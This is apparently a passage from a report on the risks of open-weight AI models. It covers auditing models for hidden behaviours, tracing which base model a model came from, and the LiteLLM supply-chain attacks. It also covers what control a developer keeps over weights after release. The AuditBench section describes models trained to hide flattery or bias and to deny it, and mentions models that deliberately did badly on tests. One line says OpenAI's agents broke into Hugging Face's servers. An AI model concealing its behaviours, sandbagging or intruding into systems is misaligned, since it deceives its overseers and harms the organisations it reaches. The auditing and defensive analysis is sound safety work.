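Some hidden behaviours need no secret word to trigger them. For example, a model might flatter users a little too much, or favour one country in discussions of foreign policy. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 versions of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, each to have one of 14 such behaviours and not to admit it. An AI agent then investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It made up to ten guesses in each run, and the run counted as a success if any guess was right.

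| What the agent could use | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus many continuations of raw text | 58.0% |
| Chat, plus many messages written by the model in the user's place | 53.2% |
| Chat, plus many answers whose opening words the agent chose | 51.6% |
| Chat, plus altering activations to make the model more honest | 22.3% |

Tools that read or changed the models' activations generally did worse than those that only used text. They helped on the easier models, raising the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%, but made results slightly worse on models with stronger training against confession. For example, models the team had altered to be more honest often confessed to faults they didn't have, and the agent wasted effort investigating them. In the hardest group, the average success rate across all tools was 22.2%.

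Having the weights still offers advantages over using an interface. The best tools need full control over the text that enters the model, including the markers that separate the user's words from the model's. Anyone with the weights has that control, but many closed services don't offer it. Sheshadri and colleagues also cite an exercise in which investigators without access to the internals could not identify models that deliberately did badly on tests.

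The agent was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, so a stronger one might find more. But the agent had ten guesses, which made success easier, and a behaviour that someone planted with brief training may leave clearer traces than one that developed gradually. A hospital should therefore treat a clean audit as weak evidence that its model has no hidden behaviour, and still limit what the model can access.

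### Where did this model come from?

Open weights can also reveal which earlier model a model was built from. On March 17, 2026, the Japanese company Rakuten released Rakuten AI 3.0, which it described as Japan's largest high-performance AI model. A government programme had paid part of the training cost. In its announcement, Rakuten (2026) credited "the best from the open source community" but did not say which model it had started from.

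Users soon identified the source of Rakuten's model. A downloadable model comes with a configuration file, which an inference engine uses to load it. Homeland Security Newswire's *Open Models Are Becoming a Tool of Chinese Statecraft* reports that this file showed Rakuten's model to be built on DeepSeek V3. Rakuten's page for the model also lists the same size as DeepSeek V3, 671 billion parameters with 37 billion active at a time. DeepSeek's licence allows such reuse but requires a copyright notice. Rakuten added the notice only after users pointed out that it was missing, according to World Journal's *日最強「國產大模型」被扒全是中國代碼 中網民酸：又贏麻了*.

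Something similar happened in September, when the Saudi company HUMAIN released a model that it called "100% Saudi". Huxiu's *中国开源大模型成全球AI底座，多国‘套壳’现象凸显* (2026) reports that commenters noticed the model was exactly the same size as MiniMax M3, from a Chinese company. The person who had announced HUMAIN's model then confirmed that it was built on M3.

Both cases were easy because neither company had disguised the model. A developer can edit a configuration file, which is plain text, to hide a model's origin. An investigator could still compare the weights, since fine-tuning often changes them only slightly. Comparing weights doesn't detect distillation, in which a developer trains a new model to imitate another's answers, because the new model has its own weights. If Rakuten had offered its model only as an online service, users would have had no configuration file to read.

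Tracing forwards, from a component to everything made with it, is much harder. In December 2023 the Stanford Internet Observatory found more than 1,000 images of child sexual abuse in LAION-5B, a public dataset of five billion captioned images. Developers had used it to train Stable Diffusion and other image generators. The Stanford report recommended withdrawing models trained on the dataset where feasible, but Cesarano and Monperrus point out that no software linked the dataset to those models. Anyone could download LAION-5B, train a model on it and publish the model without reporting that they had used the dataset, so nobody could make a complete list of the models.

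Hugging Face has a field where developers can name the model they started from. Nguyen and colleagues used it to find 419 models that developers had fine-tuned from flagged models. The true number is probably higher, because developers can leave the field blank. Casper and colleagues write that different people in different countries often modify an open-weight model several times, which makes it hard to work out who is responsible if the result is harmful.

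A software bill of materials lists each package in a program and its version, usually in one of two standard formats, SPDX or CycloneDX. When someone announces a fault in PyTorch, a hospital with these lists can search them and learn within minutes which of its programs use the faulty version. An AI bill of materials adds the model, its base model and its training datasets. The hospital can generate much of the software list automatically from its installed packages, but the weights don't come with a record of the training data, so that part of the list depends on what the developer chose to disclose.

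Each list also describes only one product, so to find every model that used LAION-5B, someone would have to combine the lists from every developer. Cesarano and Monperrus propose that developers sign short statements about what they used, which others could check by machine without seeing trade secrets. They doubt developers will do this voluntarily, because a company that admits to using a dataset may face legal claims over it. They expect regulators or customers will have to insist on it.

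## What happens when a shared component is tampered with?

A hospital with a complete list of its software packages can find out within minutes whether it is running a malicious version of one, but that version may already have been running for hours. In 2026 attackers twice published malicious releases of LiteLLM, an open-source program that many organisations place between their applications and their AI models. Both times the attackers obtained credentials that let them publish under LiteLLM's name, so they did not need a fault in its code. Operators who trusted the name installed the malicious releases.

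### Why attackers want a gateway

LiteLLM lets a program send requests to more than 100 models in one standard format. An organisation can run it as a gateway that passes each of its AI requests to the right model. The gateway therefore needs an API key, a secret code that identifies the customer, for every model account. This has security benefits because individual programs no longer need the keys and an administrator can replace a key in one place. But an intruder in the gateway can copy all the keys at once, without breaking into any AI company. Researchers at the security firm Sonatype made this point in Help Net Security's *LiteLLM PyPI packages compromised in expanding TeamPCP supply chain attacks*.

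*Three's a Crowd* (2026), by the security company Wiz, reports that LiteLLM is present in 36% of cloud environments, based on the company's own data. A hospital that runs a single local model has few keys that an attacker could steal. If it also uses LiteLLM to send non-clinical questions to closed models, the same machine may hold several keys and a database password.

### March: a scanner exposes a publishing token

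LiteLLM's developers used Trivy, an open-source security scanner from Aqua Security, to check their code before each release. In late February someone stole an access token from the Trivy project. Aqua began replacing its credentials on March 1, but it didn't cancel all the old ones at the same time. The company later said the thief could have used a token that still worked to read the new credentials. On March 19 a criminal group known as TeamPCP published a malicious version of Trivy.

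LiteLLM's pipeline, which automatically tests, builds and publishes the program, installed Trivy without pinning it to a version. Dholakia and Jaff (2026) write in *Security Townhall Updates* that it was also a mistake to run all the steps in one environment and to keep a long-lived token for publishing to PyPI there. This allowed the malicious Trivy to read the token, which a code scanner doesn't need.

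On March 24 the attackers uploaded LiteLLM 1.82.7 and 1.82.8 to PyPI. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) reports that the first went up at 10:39 UTC and that PyPI quarantined both about 40 minutes later. Wiz gives a longer period, from about 8:30 to 11:25. An operator searching its records should start from the earlier time.

The malicious code was in the PyPI packages but not in the public source on GitHub, according to researchers at Endor Labs cited in ITPro's *LiteLLM PyPI compromise*. Reading all of that source would not have revealed it. As with the xz backdoor, sloppy programming gave the attack away. Callum McMahon, a research scientist at FutureSearch, found the malware because a bug made it keep starting new copies of itself until his computer ran out of memory, according to Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM*.

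### October: the official pipeline publishes the malware

LiteLLM rebuilt its release process after March. IT-Administrator's *LiteLLM* lists the new safeguards, including a private release repository, signed container images and a rule that only one account, tied to a particular laptop in the office, could publish. On October 21 attackers got past all of them, and LiteLLM said its own pipeline "built, signed and published" the malicious version 1.107.0.

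The Vanguard USA's *How one unrevoked key let attackers poison LiteLLM* (2026) summarises the project's investigation of the attack. On May 27, a configuration file containing the master key to an experimental LiteLLM service ended up in a public repository. The team marked the exposed keys for cancellation, but nobody cancelled the master key. On October 10, an attacker used it to enter the service and found a GitHub token belonging to the owner of LiteLLM's account. The token gave access to every LiteLLM repository, and the attacker used it to steal two engineers' tokens.

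Earlier in the week of the attack, the team had relaxed the laptop rule so that two engineers could deliver bug fixes to customers every day. After the change, any engineer could start a release and any other engineer could approve it. The attacker used one stolen token to start the malicious release and another to approve it. Requiring two accounts did not guarantee that two people had agreed to the release.

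The attacker also changed the pipeline to take its code from a repository called Berri-AI/litellm, which differs from the real BerriAI/litellm by one hyphen. The official source for version 1.107.0 stayed clean. Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* reports that PyPI offered the malicious package from 11:39 to 13:23 UTC and that the container images were available from 11:46 to 14:20. The build records for the image listed the false repository as its source. An operator whose software accepted only images built from the real repository would probably have rejected this image, even though its signature was valid.

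Both compromises resulted from a leak that people already knew about. Aqua had started to replace its credentials and LiteLLM had marked its key for cancellation, but neither completed the process.

### How far did the malware reach?

The security firm Socket puts LiteLLM's downloads at about 23 million a week. At that rate, if every download had fetched the newest version, PyPI would have delivered the October malware about 237,000 times in 104 minutes. Wiz used a database of PyPI downloads to put the number at about 49,000, a fifth of that. Most of the other downloads were probably requests for a particular older version. The comparison is rough, because downloads vary by the hour. There may also have been fewer than 49,000 victims, since one company's automated builds can download the same package many times a day.

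The best-known figure for March comes from the security firm Hudson Rock, which in August linked a stolen 153-gigabyte archive to 2,488 corporate domains, including those of AWS, Samsung and Cisco. Another firm, CloudSEK, counted close to 2,500 organisations.

Many of these organisations may never have installed the malicious LiteLLM packages. SOCRadar's *LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack* (2026) examined 2,188 records of organisations exposed in the same campaign. In 95% of them, the attackers were collecting data before the LiteLLM packages went online, and the earliest record dates from 18 minutes after the malicious Trivy release. SOCRadar doesn't say whether it used the same archive as Hudson Rock, but the two figures are similar and both appeared in August. The 2,488 domains are therefore better evidence of what the attackers collected across the whole campaign than of what they collected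 through LiteLLM in the 40 minutes its malicious packages were online. SOCRadar also warns that an organisation's data appearing in the archive doesn't confirm that anyone used it against them.

SOCRadar's claim that 40 minutes of exposure meant hundreds of thousands of installations doesn't fit its own figure of 3.4 million downloads a day. That rate gives about 94,000 downloads in 40 minutes, and some of those may not have fetched the newest version.

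### What the operator could still do

Suppose the hospital's LiteLLM gateway installed the malicious release on each occasion. The table shows which of the five abilities the hospital still had.

| Ability | March | October |
|---|---|---|
| Inspect | Could compare the package with the clean source on GitHub | Could do the same, but the malware was compiled and therefore harder to read |
| Change | Could delete the malicious files, but not undo the theft | Could delete them too, preferably without starting Python, because each start ran the malware again |
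| Stop | Could shut down the gateway; a thief could use the copied keys until the hospital cancelled them | The same; the attacker began testing stolen AWS keys about four and a half hours after taking them |
| Replace | Could return to version 1.82.6 at once; a new clean version came out on March 30 | Could return to version 1.106.2 at once |
| Trace | Could search its build records for the two versions; the malware encrypted what it sent, so network records would not show which secrets had left | Could search for the one version; the attacker had deleted some of the pipeline's records, which slowed LiteLLM's investigation |

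LiteLLM told affected users to replace every secret on the machine, including cloud keys, database passwords and Kubernetes tokens, which is harder than removing the program. Someone has to cancel each secret with the service that issued it and then update every program that used it. Sonatype also advised that rebuilding the whole system from a clean copy may be safest. If the hospital has 40 such secrets and each takes an hour to find, replace and test, one person needs a full working week. The October attacker needed an afternoon, so the hospital should start with the secrets that give access to the most systems.

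Users of LiteLLM's official container image had nothing to clean up in March, because the image listed exact versions of its dependencies. Others had LiteLLM only as a transitive dependency of a framework such as CrewAI or MLflow, so they had to search for a program they might not have known they had.

### Model files that run code

A model file can also carry malicious code. Many older PyTorch models use pickle, a Python format that stores instructions for rebuilding objects in memory. These instructions can call almost any function, so loading a malicious file can run an attacker's program before anyone uses the model. PyTorch also has a stricter way to load these files, which is safer now that its maintainers have fixed a critical flaw in it.

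The safetensors format is safer because it holds only the weights and a short description of their names, sizes and number formats, so a program reading it has nothing to execute. An operator can convert an old model once, on an isolated machine, and then use the new file everywhere. Converting doesn't remove a backdoor trained into the weights, and it doesn't help with models that come with their own Python code. Hugging Face's Transformers library normally runs such code only if the developer sets an option called trust_remote_code. Nguyen and colleagues found programs that turn on this option while loading a model that a security database had flagged.

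Their study traces the spread of one flagged model, a small classifier of emotional tone called distilbert-student. People had downloaded it more than 655,000 times. It appears in 449 GitHub repositories and 82 applications on Hugging Face, and developers have fine-tuned 24 other models from it, only four of which switched to the safetensors format. Five of the repositories publish container images that include the model. An operator who installs one of these images may never see the warning on the model's page.

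The flagged models appear in 1,239 Hugging Face applications and in repositories that produce 185 software packages, mostly container images. These counts of exposure overstate the danger, partly because the model with the most references is a dummy that Hugging Face made for automated tests. Fine-tuning also usually saves the weights to a new file without any malicious code from the old one, although the developer who loaded the old file may already have run that code. The database flagged 43 of the 419 models that developers had fine-tuned from flagged ones.

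An intruder could also go after the model hub itself: by OpenAI's own account, its agents broke into Hugging Face's servers in July 2026.

### Defences for people who install software

Pinning protected users in both attacks if they pinned to something that could not change, such as a hash. A project's maintainers can move a version label on GitHub to different code. In March the attackers moved 76 of the 77 version labels on Trivy's plug-in for GitHub to malicious code, so projects that had pinned to one of those labels received the malware. In October the container label "main-stable" pointed to the malicious image for two and a half hours.

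Pinning also keeps old faults in place. After the March attack, LiteLLM suggested version 1.82.6 as a safe choice. A month later, it announced that a flaw in how the gateway checked API keys could let an attacker insert commands into a database query. The flaw affected versions 1.81.16 to 1.83.6, so a hospital that stayed on 1.82.6 as advised avoided the March malware but was still vulnerable to this attack.

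Waiting a few days before each update is a compromise. PyPI removed both sets of malicious packages within hours, so a three-day wait would have avoided them. GitHub's update tool, Dependabot, now waits three days by default but makes an exception for security fixes, according to Slashdot's *New GitHub, PyPI Policies Hope to Boost Supply Chain Security* (2026). An example with invented numbers shows why the exception makes sense. Suppose one release in 10,000 is malicious and outsiders always discover it within three days. Waiting then avoids a risk of 0.01% per update. But if the release fixes a known flaw, and attackers have a 0.1% chance each day of breaking into the hospital through that flaw, waiting three days adds a risk of:

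3 × 0.1% = 0.3%.

That is 30 times the risk the hospital avoided. For a release that only adds features, waiting costs the hospital almost nothing.

It is hard to know which releases contain security fixes. LiteLLM published the corrected version before it announced the API key flaw, so an operator who skipped the wait only for announced fixes would have installed it late. Attackers may spot the flaw first by studying the public fix, and LiteLLM warns that AI agents make this easier. Waiting also works better if someone else tries the new release sooner. McMahon discovered the March malware by running it. Security companies that examine new packages as they appear can do some of this checking. However, a three-day wait would not have stopped the xz backdoor, which went unnoticed for five weeks.

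A private mirror lets an operator decide which versions its machines can install. The hospital would keep approved packages on its own server and block its machines from downloading from PyPI. Someone has to review new versions, because a mirror that copies everything automatically would copy the malware too. They also have to add urgent fixes quickly. For a small hospital, this could take more staff time than running the model.

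In November LiteLLM opened its own private registry. Organisations that use it will get fixes for the most severe flaws first, and everyone else will get them when LiteLLM publishes the code. This gives attackers less time to study a fix before the registry's users install it, but it also leaves users of the public version exposed for longer to flaws that LiteLLM already knows how to fix.

Even after installing malware, an operator can limit the damage by restricting which outside addresses its machines can connect to. Both versions of the malware sent stolen data to such addresses, so allowing the hospital's gateway to connect only to its chosen AI providers would have blocked the usual route. In March, the malware also had a fallback that published the data from the victim's own GitHub account. Build machines often need access to GitHub, so the restriction would have protected them less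 well than it protected the gateway.

### Defences for people who publish software

Short-lived publishing credentials would have made the March attack much harder. With PyPI's Trusted Publishing, a project's pipeline proves its identity to PyPI and receives a token that soon expires, so the project doesn't store a permanent one. Setup is usually quick, though it makes the project depend on the company that runs its pipeline. LiteLLM adopted Trusted Publishing after March. Trusted Publishing did not help in October, because the attackers controlled the pipeline and could use it to publish.

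LiteLLM also separated its tests, security scans and publishing, so that a malicious scanner could no longer reach the publishing step. Each barrier takes work to maintain and can delay a release. Such delays can lead a team to weaken its own defences, as happened when LiteLLM relaxed the laptop rule to get fixes to customers faster. A safeguard that delays urgent fixes needs an emergency procedure that is nearly as strict, or people under pressure will make an exception.

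In July 2026, PyPI also began rejecting new files for releases more than 14 days old. A release can include many files, for different operating systems and versions of Python, and maintainers could previously add files at any time. Someone with a stolen token could have added a malicious file to a release that was years old, and an operator who had pinned the version number but not the hash might then have installed it. PyPI knew of no attack that had used this method.

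The rule causes maintainers little trouble. Supporting Python 3.14 is a common reason to add files to an old release, but PyPI's *Releases now reject new files after 14 days* (2026) reports that only 56 of the 15,000 projects it examined had added files for that purpose after more than 14 days. The developers' discussion, *Restricting "open ended" releases on PyPI*, gives a broader count of 1,295 projects that, over about a year, had added any kind of file that late. These projects now have to publish a new version instead. Some developers complained that the rule also broke their automated tests on PyPI's practice site. The rule would not have stopped either LiteLLM attack, because both used new version numbers.

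### Would closed software have been safer?

Closed suppliers have had similar failures. In 2019 attackers working for Russian intelligence got into the build system of SolarWinds, a company that sells network management software, and in early 2020 they added a backdoor to its official updates. SolarWinds signed the updates without knowing about the backdoor, and up to 18,000 customers installed them. The backdoor went unnoticed for about nine months, until the security company FireEye found it while investigating a break-in to its own network.

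The LiteLLM malware lasted hours, far less than the SolarWinds malware, but openness explains only part of the difference. The SolarWinds attackers were patient and careful, while TeamPCP's LiteLLM malware crashed computers. Outsiders can reverse-engineer a closed program, as FireEye did with SolarWinds, but they can't compare it with public source code. That comparison let researchers quickly confirm that LiteLLM's source was clean and its packages were not. SolarWinds' customers couldn't build a clean copy themselves and had to wait for the company to release one.

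A supplier can do great harm by mistake, without any attacker. In July 2024, CrowdStrike, whose closed security software runs on many companies' computers, sent out a faulty file that crashed about 8.5 million Windows machines. Customers could keep CrowdStrike's main program one version behind, but that setting didn't cover this kind of file. They could delete the file by hand on each machine, but they couldn't fix the flaw in the program that caused the crash. CrowdStrike later gave customers more control over when they receive such files, so a closed supplier can offer this kind of control if it chooses to.

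Closed distribution protected some LiteLLM customers. The October attack did not affect the private release for enterprises, and the March attack did not affect the hosted service. A hospital that uses a hosted gateway has no package to pin or server to rebuild. If attackers break into the service, the hospital can cancel its keys and stop sending requests, but it depends on the provider to find out what the attackers took.

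## Who controls a model once its weights are public?

PyPI took down the malicious LiteLLM releases within hours, but it couldn't delete the copies that people had already installed. Similarly, a company that publishes a model's weights can stop distributing them, but anyone who has already downloaded a copy can keep running the model.

### What changes hands on release

A developer that runs a model on its own servers can watch how people use it, limit each customer's requests, ban a customer, update the safeguards or shut the model down. Toh and Jain (2026) point out in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* that the developer loses all of these powers over a copy once someone downloads it. The developer's safety tests also lose some of their value, because people may run many altered versions of the model that nobody has tested.

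*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), notes that users gain a model no provider can change or discontinue. A hospital with its own copy can run it privately and fine-tune it. The hospital also takes over some of the developer's work. If researchers discover that the model gives dangerous advice about drug doses, the developer can publish a corrected version, but the hospital has to hear about it, test it and install it.

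These gains are smaller for users who cannot run the model themselves. The largest open-weight models, such as Moonshot's Kimi, don't fit on a server like the one in Bonn, so most hospitals would have to rent them from a cloud company, which could monitor the hospitals or cut them off. But a hospital could switch to another company that offers the same weights, while a customer of a closed model often has nowhere else to get it.

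A licence gives the developer some legal control. Meta's licence prohibits military use of its Llama models, but *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) reports that people allegedly used them for Chinese military purposes anyway. To enforce a licence, a developer has to discover the violation and sue in a court that the user will obey.

A developer can't take back a model's weights once they are public. Delaying release therefore keeps the choice open, though in the meantime nobody else gets the benefits of having the weights.

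### Two OpenAI models

Casper and colleagues contrast two OpenAI models. In April 2025 OpenAI could undo the update that had made GPT-4o flatter its users. In August 2025 it published the weights of gpt-oss-120b, which people later downloaded from Hugging Face more than 3 million times a month. If evaluators had found the same fault in gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI could have released a better version and asked Hugging Face to remove the old one, but the copies people already had would have kept working.

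OpenAI delayed gpt-oss in July for extra safety tests. In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel describe how OpenAI staff trained the model to do harmful tasks and then measured what it could do. This was a better test than examining the model as released, because anyone could alter it after release. OpenAI concluded that gpt-oss was not substantially more dangerous than existing models.

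*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) reports that gpt-oss-120b scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's leading closed model on a test of practical biology knowledge relevant to weapons. Other leading open-weight models scored about the same, and the best models came within five points of OpenAI's estimate for human experts. According to Zhang, OpenAI's report also accepted that the release could add some new biological risk. This is consistent with OpenAI's conclusion, because the added risk could be small.

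Casper and colleagues know of no other leading open-weight model whose developer reported tests of this kind before release. DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar ability within weeks of OpenAI's gpt-oss without publishing comparable tests. No common standard required any of the three companies to run them.

### When the provider changes a closed model

A closed developer can correct a fault for everyone, but it can also change a model that users were happy with. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4. On a test of 1,000 numbers, half of them prime, GPT-4's accuracy at identifying primes fell from 84% to 51%. Over the same period, the accuracy of OpenAI's older GPT-3.5 rose from 49.6% to 76.2%. On questions from the US medical licensing exam, which matter more to a hospital, GPT-4's accuracy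 fell less, from 86.6% to 82.1%.

GPT-4's decline at identifying prime numbers was smaller than its scores suggest. The June version called nearly every number composite (not prime), an answer that would score 50% on this test if given every time, because half the numbers are composite. Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* reported that the study's first draft used only prime numbers, so the same answer lowered GPT-4's score from 97.6% to 2.4%.

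AI as Normal Technology's *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* criticised that draft. It repeated the test with 500 composite numbers and found that the March version almost always guessed "prime", while the June version almost always guessed "composite". It concluded that GPT-4's behaviour had changed, but found no evidence that the model had become less capable.

Chen and colleagues then added composite numbers to their own test, which only partly answers the criticism. The March version got about 70% of these right, so it wasn't guessing "prime" every time. But they picked the composites at random, and about 95% of those in that range have a factor below 30. The critics had left such numbers out because some are easy to spot. The March version may have done little more than recognise even numbers and multiples of five.

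The June version had also mostly stopped working through the problem in steps, even though it was instructed to. The average answer shrank from 638 characters to four. A customer whose program depended on those steps would have had to rewrite the program, whether or not the model could still produce them.

Chen and colleagues could compare the two versions because OpenAI sold them as snapshots, dated versions that customers can request by name. Customers can also use a general name, which the provider redirects to newer versions. Unannounced changes mainly affect people who use the general name or a chat app. Willison (2023), a programmer who doubted that GPT-4 had got worse, still complained that OpenAI published no release notes explaining its changes.

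The major providers still offer both kinds of name. A customer who pins a snapshot can use it until the provider retires it. After that, requests fail or go to a newer model. In 2023 OpenAI kept snapshots for only a few months. By 2025 Anthropic promised at least 60 days' notice before retiring a public model. Users of chat apps may get no notice. In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in ChatGPT, then brought GPT-4o back for paying users within days because so many users complained.

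A pinned snapshot can also behave differently if the provider changes the filters or software around it. In August and September 2025, faults in Anthropic's serving systems made some of Claude's answers worse, although the company had not changed the models. A hospital that runs its own copy has to fix such faults itself, but it decides when to update the software and has no deadline for testing a replacement model.

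### Can a developer keep some control after release?

Some developers try to build limits into the weights that survive when others modify the model. The most promising method so far is to filter dangerous material out of the training data, so the model never learns it. Casper and colleagues describe work by O'Brien and others, who filtered out text about biological threats using less than 1% of the computing power needed for training. The resulting model withstood thousands of steps of harmful further training. In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write that filtering can prevent such retraining ten times as effectively as safeguards added afterwards.

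The filter that O'Brien and others used also removed many harmless documents. Filtering seems to work best for a whole field of science, and less well for narrow topics or for habits such as refusing harmful requests. One attempt at filtering for gpt-oss was ineffective. Filtering may be especially hard to apply to hacking, because defenders need much of the same knowledge as attackers. A filtered model can also use dangerous information that someone gives it. The model that O'Brien and others trained could answer questions about biological threats when it had a textbook or scientific paper containing the answer.

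Developers can also train a finished model to resist harmful modification. Research papers often report that a model withstood thousands of harmful examples, but outside testers have usually overcome the best defences within several hundred training steps. Defences that last longer tend to make the model less knowledgeable and less fluent. Even thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars, so computing costs are unlikely to deter anyone. Collecting suitable training data might be a bigger obstacle, but researchers don't yet know how much it slows an attacker.

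Staged release lets a developer find problems while it can still fix them. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* describes how the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in 2026. Vetted security partners first tested the model in controlled settings, other users then got access through Z.ai's servers, and Z.ai published the weights once it finished its safety evaluations.

GLM-5.3 still had considerable hacking ability after all these stages. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3 could turn security fixes for Firefox into working attacks before users received the fixes. It did this for six releases, at about $1,000 each. The staged release gave defenders some time to prepare but did not prevent the public from getting this ability.

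A developer could also keep part of a model on its own servers, or encrypt the weights so that they work only with its permission. Users of a split model would have to wait for messages to travel to and from those servers for each piece of text. Calculating with encrypted weights is practical only for models with tens of millions of parameters, and gpt-oss-120b has well over 100 billion. With either method, the developer keeps control only because users can't run the model independently.

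Watermarks and fingerprints help with tracing. A watermark can be a hidden pattern in a model's text, but anyone who runs the model can turn off the software that adds it. Developers can instead put a mark in the weights, which is harder to remove, though making it both durable and unnoticeable is difficult. Meta might use such a mark, or a comparison of two models' weights, to find out that a company had built a product on Llama in breach of its licence, but neither method would let Meta switch the product off.

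Hosting sites can make copies harder to find by removing them. Bengio and colleagues consider removal from sites such as Hugging Face and GitHub a significant barrier for casual malicious users, but not for determined ones, who can get the files elsewhere. The sites also have trouble finding the models that break their rules. In 2025 Hugging Face hosted thousands of versions of advanced models with their safeguards deliberately removed. Deleting all of these versions would also hurt the many people who use them for harmless purposes, for example because the original model refuses too many reasonable questions.

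### Deciding before release

Most controls end when a model is released, so the main decision comes before release. Z.ai and the AI safety organisation Concordia AI published a framework in November 2026 to guide that decision. It sorts models into three zones.

| Zone | Risk, including from altered versions | What the developer should do |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Broadly acceptable | Publish the weights with documentation, and watch for reports of harm |
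| Yellow | Tolerable with extra safeguards | Release in stages, or limit access to approved users |
| Red | Unacceptable | Suspend the release and evaluate the model again |

To place a model in a zone, the developer considers what the model can do, who might misuse it, where people might run it and how well society can withstand the harm. The developer should test the most dangerous version that a well-funded team could make from the weights, as OpenAI tried to do with gpt-oss. The framework therefore sets stricter limits for open models than for closed ones. A closed model might be acceptable because its developer can ban abusers, while an open model with the same abilities might not be.

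Under the framework, a model that is too dangerous to release today may become acceptable later, once society has better defences. This is sensible for a single country, but published weights reach every country at once. A model might be safe for well-protected hospitals in one country but dangerous for hospitals elsewhere that still run old software.

The framework also sets no numerical threshold for unacceptable risk and relies on a "holistic judgment" instead. Two developers could therefore put the same model in different zones, and a company such as Z.ai that competes by releasing open models has a reason to choose the lower-risk zone. Outside auditors could reduce this problem, and the framework recommends an independent audit for any open model that exceeds the closed frontier. If a released model turns out to belong in the red zone, the developer can't withdraw it and has to rely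 on hosting sites, other companies and the public to limit the damage.

Bengio and colleagues are less specific. They write that developers should evaluate the risks of open-weight models, including those from altered versions, before releasing them. For models that aren't capable enough to be dangerous, they think the benefits of publishing the weights may outweigh the added risk. Z.ai and Concordia AI also want only light measures for models well below the frontier.

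### How far behind are open models?

A developer's power to withdraw a dangerous closed model matters most while no open model can do the same things. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures this period in days. For each open model, Raschka finds the date when a publicly available closed model first reached the same score on a common index. When Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on November 4, 2026, the model was 64 days behind. By December 3 it was 93 days behind, because no better open model had appeared.

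Epoch AI uses its own index. AISI tests hacking skills with 70 short tasks and several simulated networks, including a company network with a 32-step attack that would take an expert about 20 hours. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on public tests with results on private ones, whose questions outsiders cannot see.

| Source | What it measured | Date | How far open models were behind |
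|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka | General ability, best open model | December 2026 | 93 days |
| Raschka | General ability, best US open model | December 2026 | 177 days |
| Epoch AI | General ability, average since January | May 2026 | 4 months |
| Epoch AI | Cyber ability | October 2026 | 6–7 months |
| AISI | Cyber ability | July 2026 | 4–7 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | 8 private tests | 2026 | 8–10 months |
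| *How far behind are open models?* | 9 public tests | 2026 | 4–6 months |

The longer delay on private tests suggests that public tests make open models look better than they are, perhaps because developers can prepare for them. Closed developers may also have stronger models that they haven't released. Either would make the real gap larger than Raschka's 93 days.

The gap could grow to nine months as Chinese developers lose access to advanced chips and to the answers of closed models, which they may use for training, according to an estimate reported in Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. On another index, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 and Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 47.

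If a closed developer discovered a dangerous hacking ability and withdrew the model, defenders might have about half a year before an open model had the same ability. A company could patch many of its systems in that time, but a hospital with old medical devices might not be able to. AISI's test networks had no active defenders, so its results are better evidence of which models have similar abilities than of how a model would do against a guarded network.

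### Correcting mistakes

Critics of open release point out that people seldom foresee every danger of a new technology, and normally find and correct some dangers only after it is in use. Once a model's weights are public, nobody can correct every copy. Özcan and colleagues therefore argue that, until better safeguards and standards exist, each new open-weight model is "another uncontrolled experiment on the public". Toh and Jain would keep open weights for less capable models but allow only vetted organisations to use the most capable ones, under rules set by regulators.

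Defenders of open weights reply that mistakes by a few closed providers can affect everyone. The GPT-4o episode supports both sides, because OpenAI's control over the model let the faulty update reach everyone and also let the company undo it for everyone. However, many open models share a common base, so its flaws can also spread widely, and each user has to install the correction separately.

Good evidence shows that developers can't recall released weights and that people can remove most current safeguards. Casper and colleagues report that modified open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. The developers of these generators can improve later versions but can't withdraw the ones people already use. Özcan and colleagues wrote in July 2025 that they had not yet seen widespread catastrophic misuse of open-weight models,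 but warned that this did not prove the models safe, since the models were quickly becoming more capable.

The evidence about closed models is narrower. Chen and colleagues showed that a provider's updates can change a model's behaviour a great deal in three months, which supports the case for giving users a fixed version. They did not measure the harm these changes cause or compare it with the harm from open models.

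### Is the added risk what matters?

Defenders also argue that a release should count as dangerous only if it carries marginal risk, meaning danger beyond what already exists. If people can already get the same help from another open model or a textbook, publishing one more model may change little. OpenAI's comparison of gpt-oss with existing models follows this reasoning.

The difficulty is what to compare a new model with. Suppose that 20 developers release models one after another, and that each model raises the chance of serious misuse by 5% compared with what was available just before. After all 20 releases, the chance has grown by a factor of:

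1.05^20 ≈ 2.65.

Every developer could truthfully say that its own model had added little risk, even though the total had more than doubled. Bengio and colleagues warn about this kind of accumulation. One remedy is to compare every model with the tools that existed on a fixed date, but this would hold a developer responsible for risks that others had already created and that it could not reduce by keeping its own model closed. Marginal risk is therefore a reasonable guide for a single developer, but a government also has to watch the total.

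The gpt-oss tests measured only part of this risk, because they compared models' knowledge of biology, and a person who wants to cause harm also needs skills, equipment, money and time. Zhang argues that developers often leave their assumptions about the attacker vague. A model that adds nothing for a trained biologist might help a novice a great deal, so a finding of low marginal risk means little unless the developer specifies the attacker's abilities.

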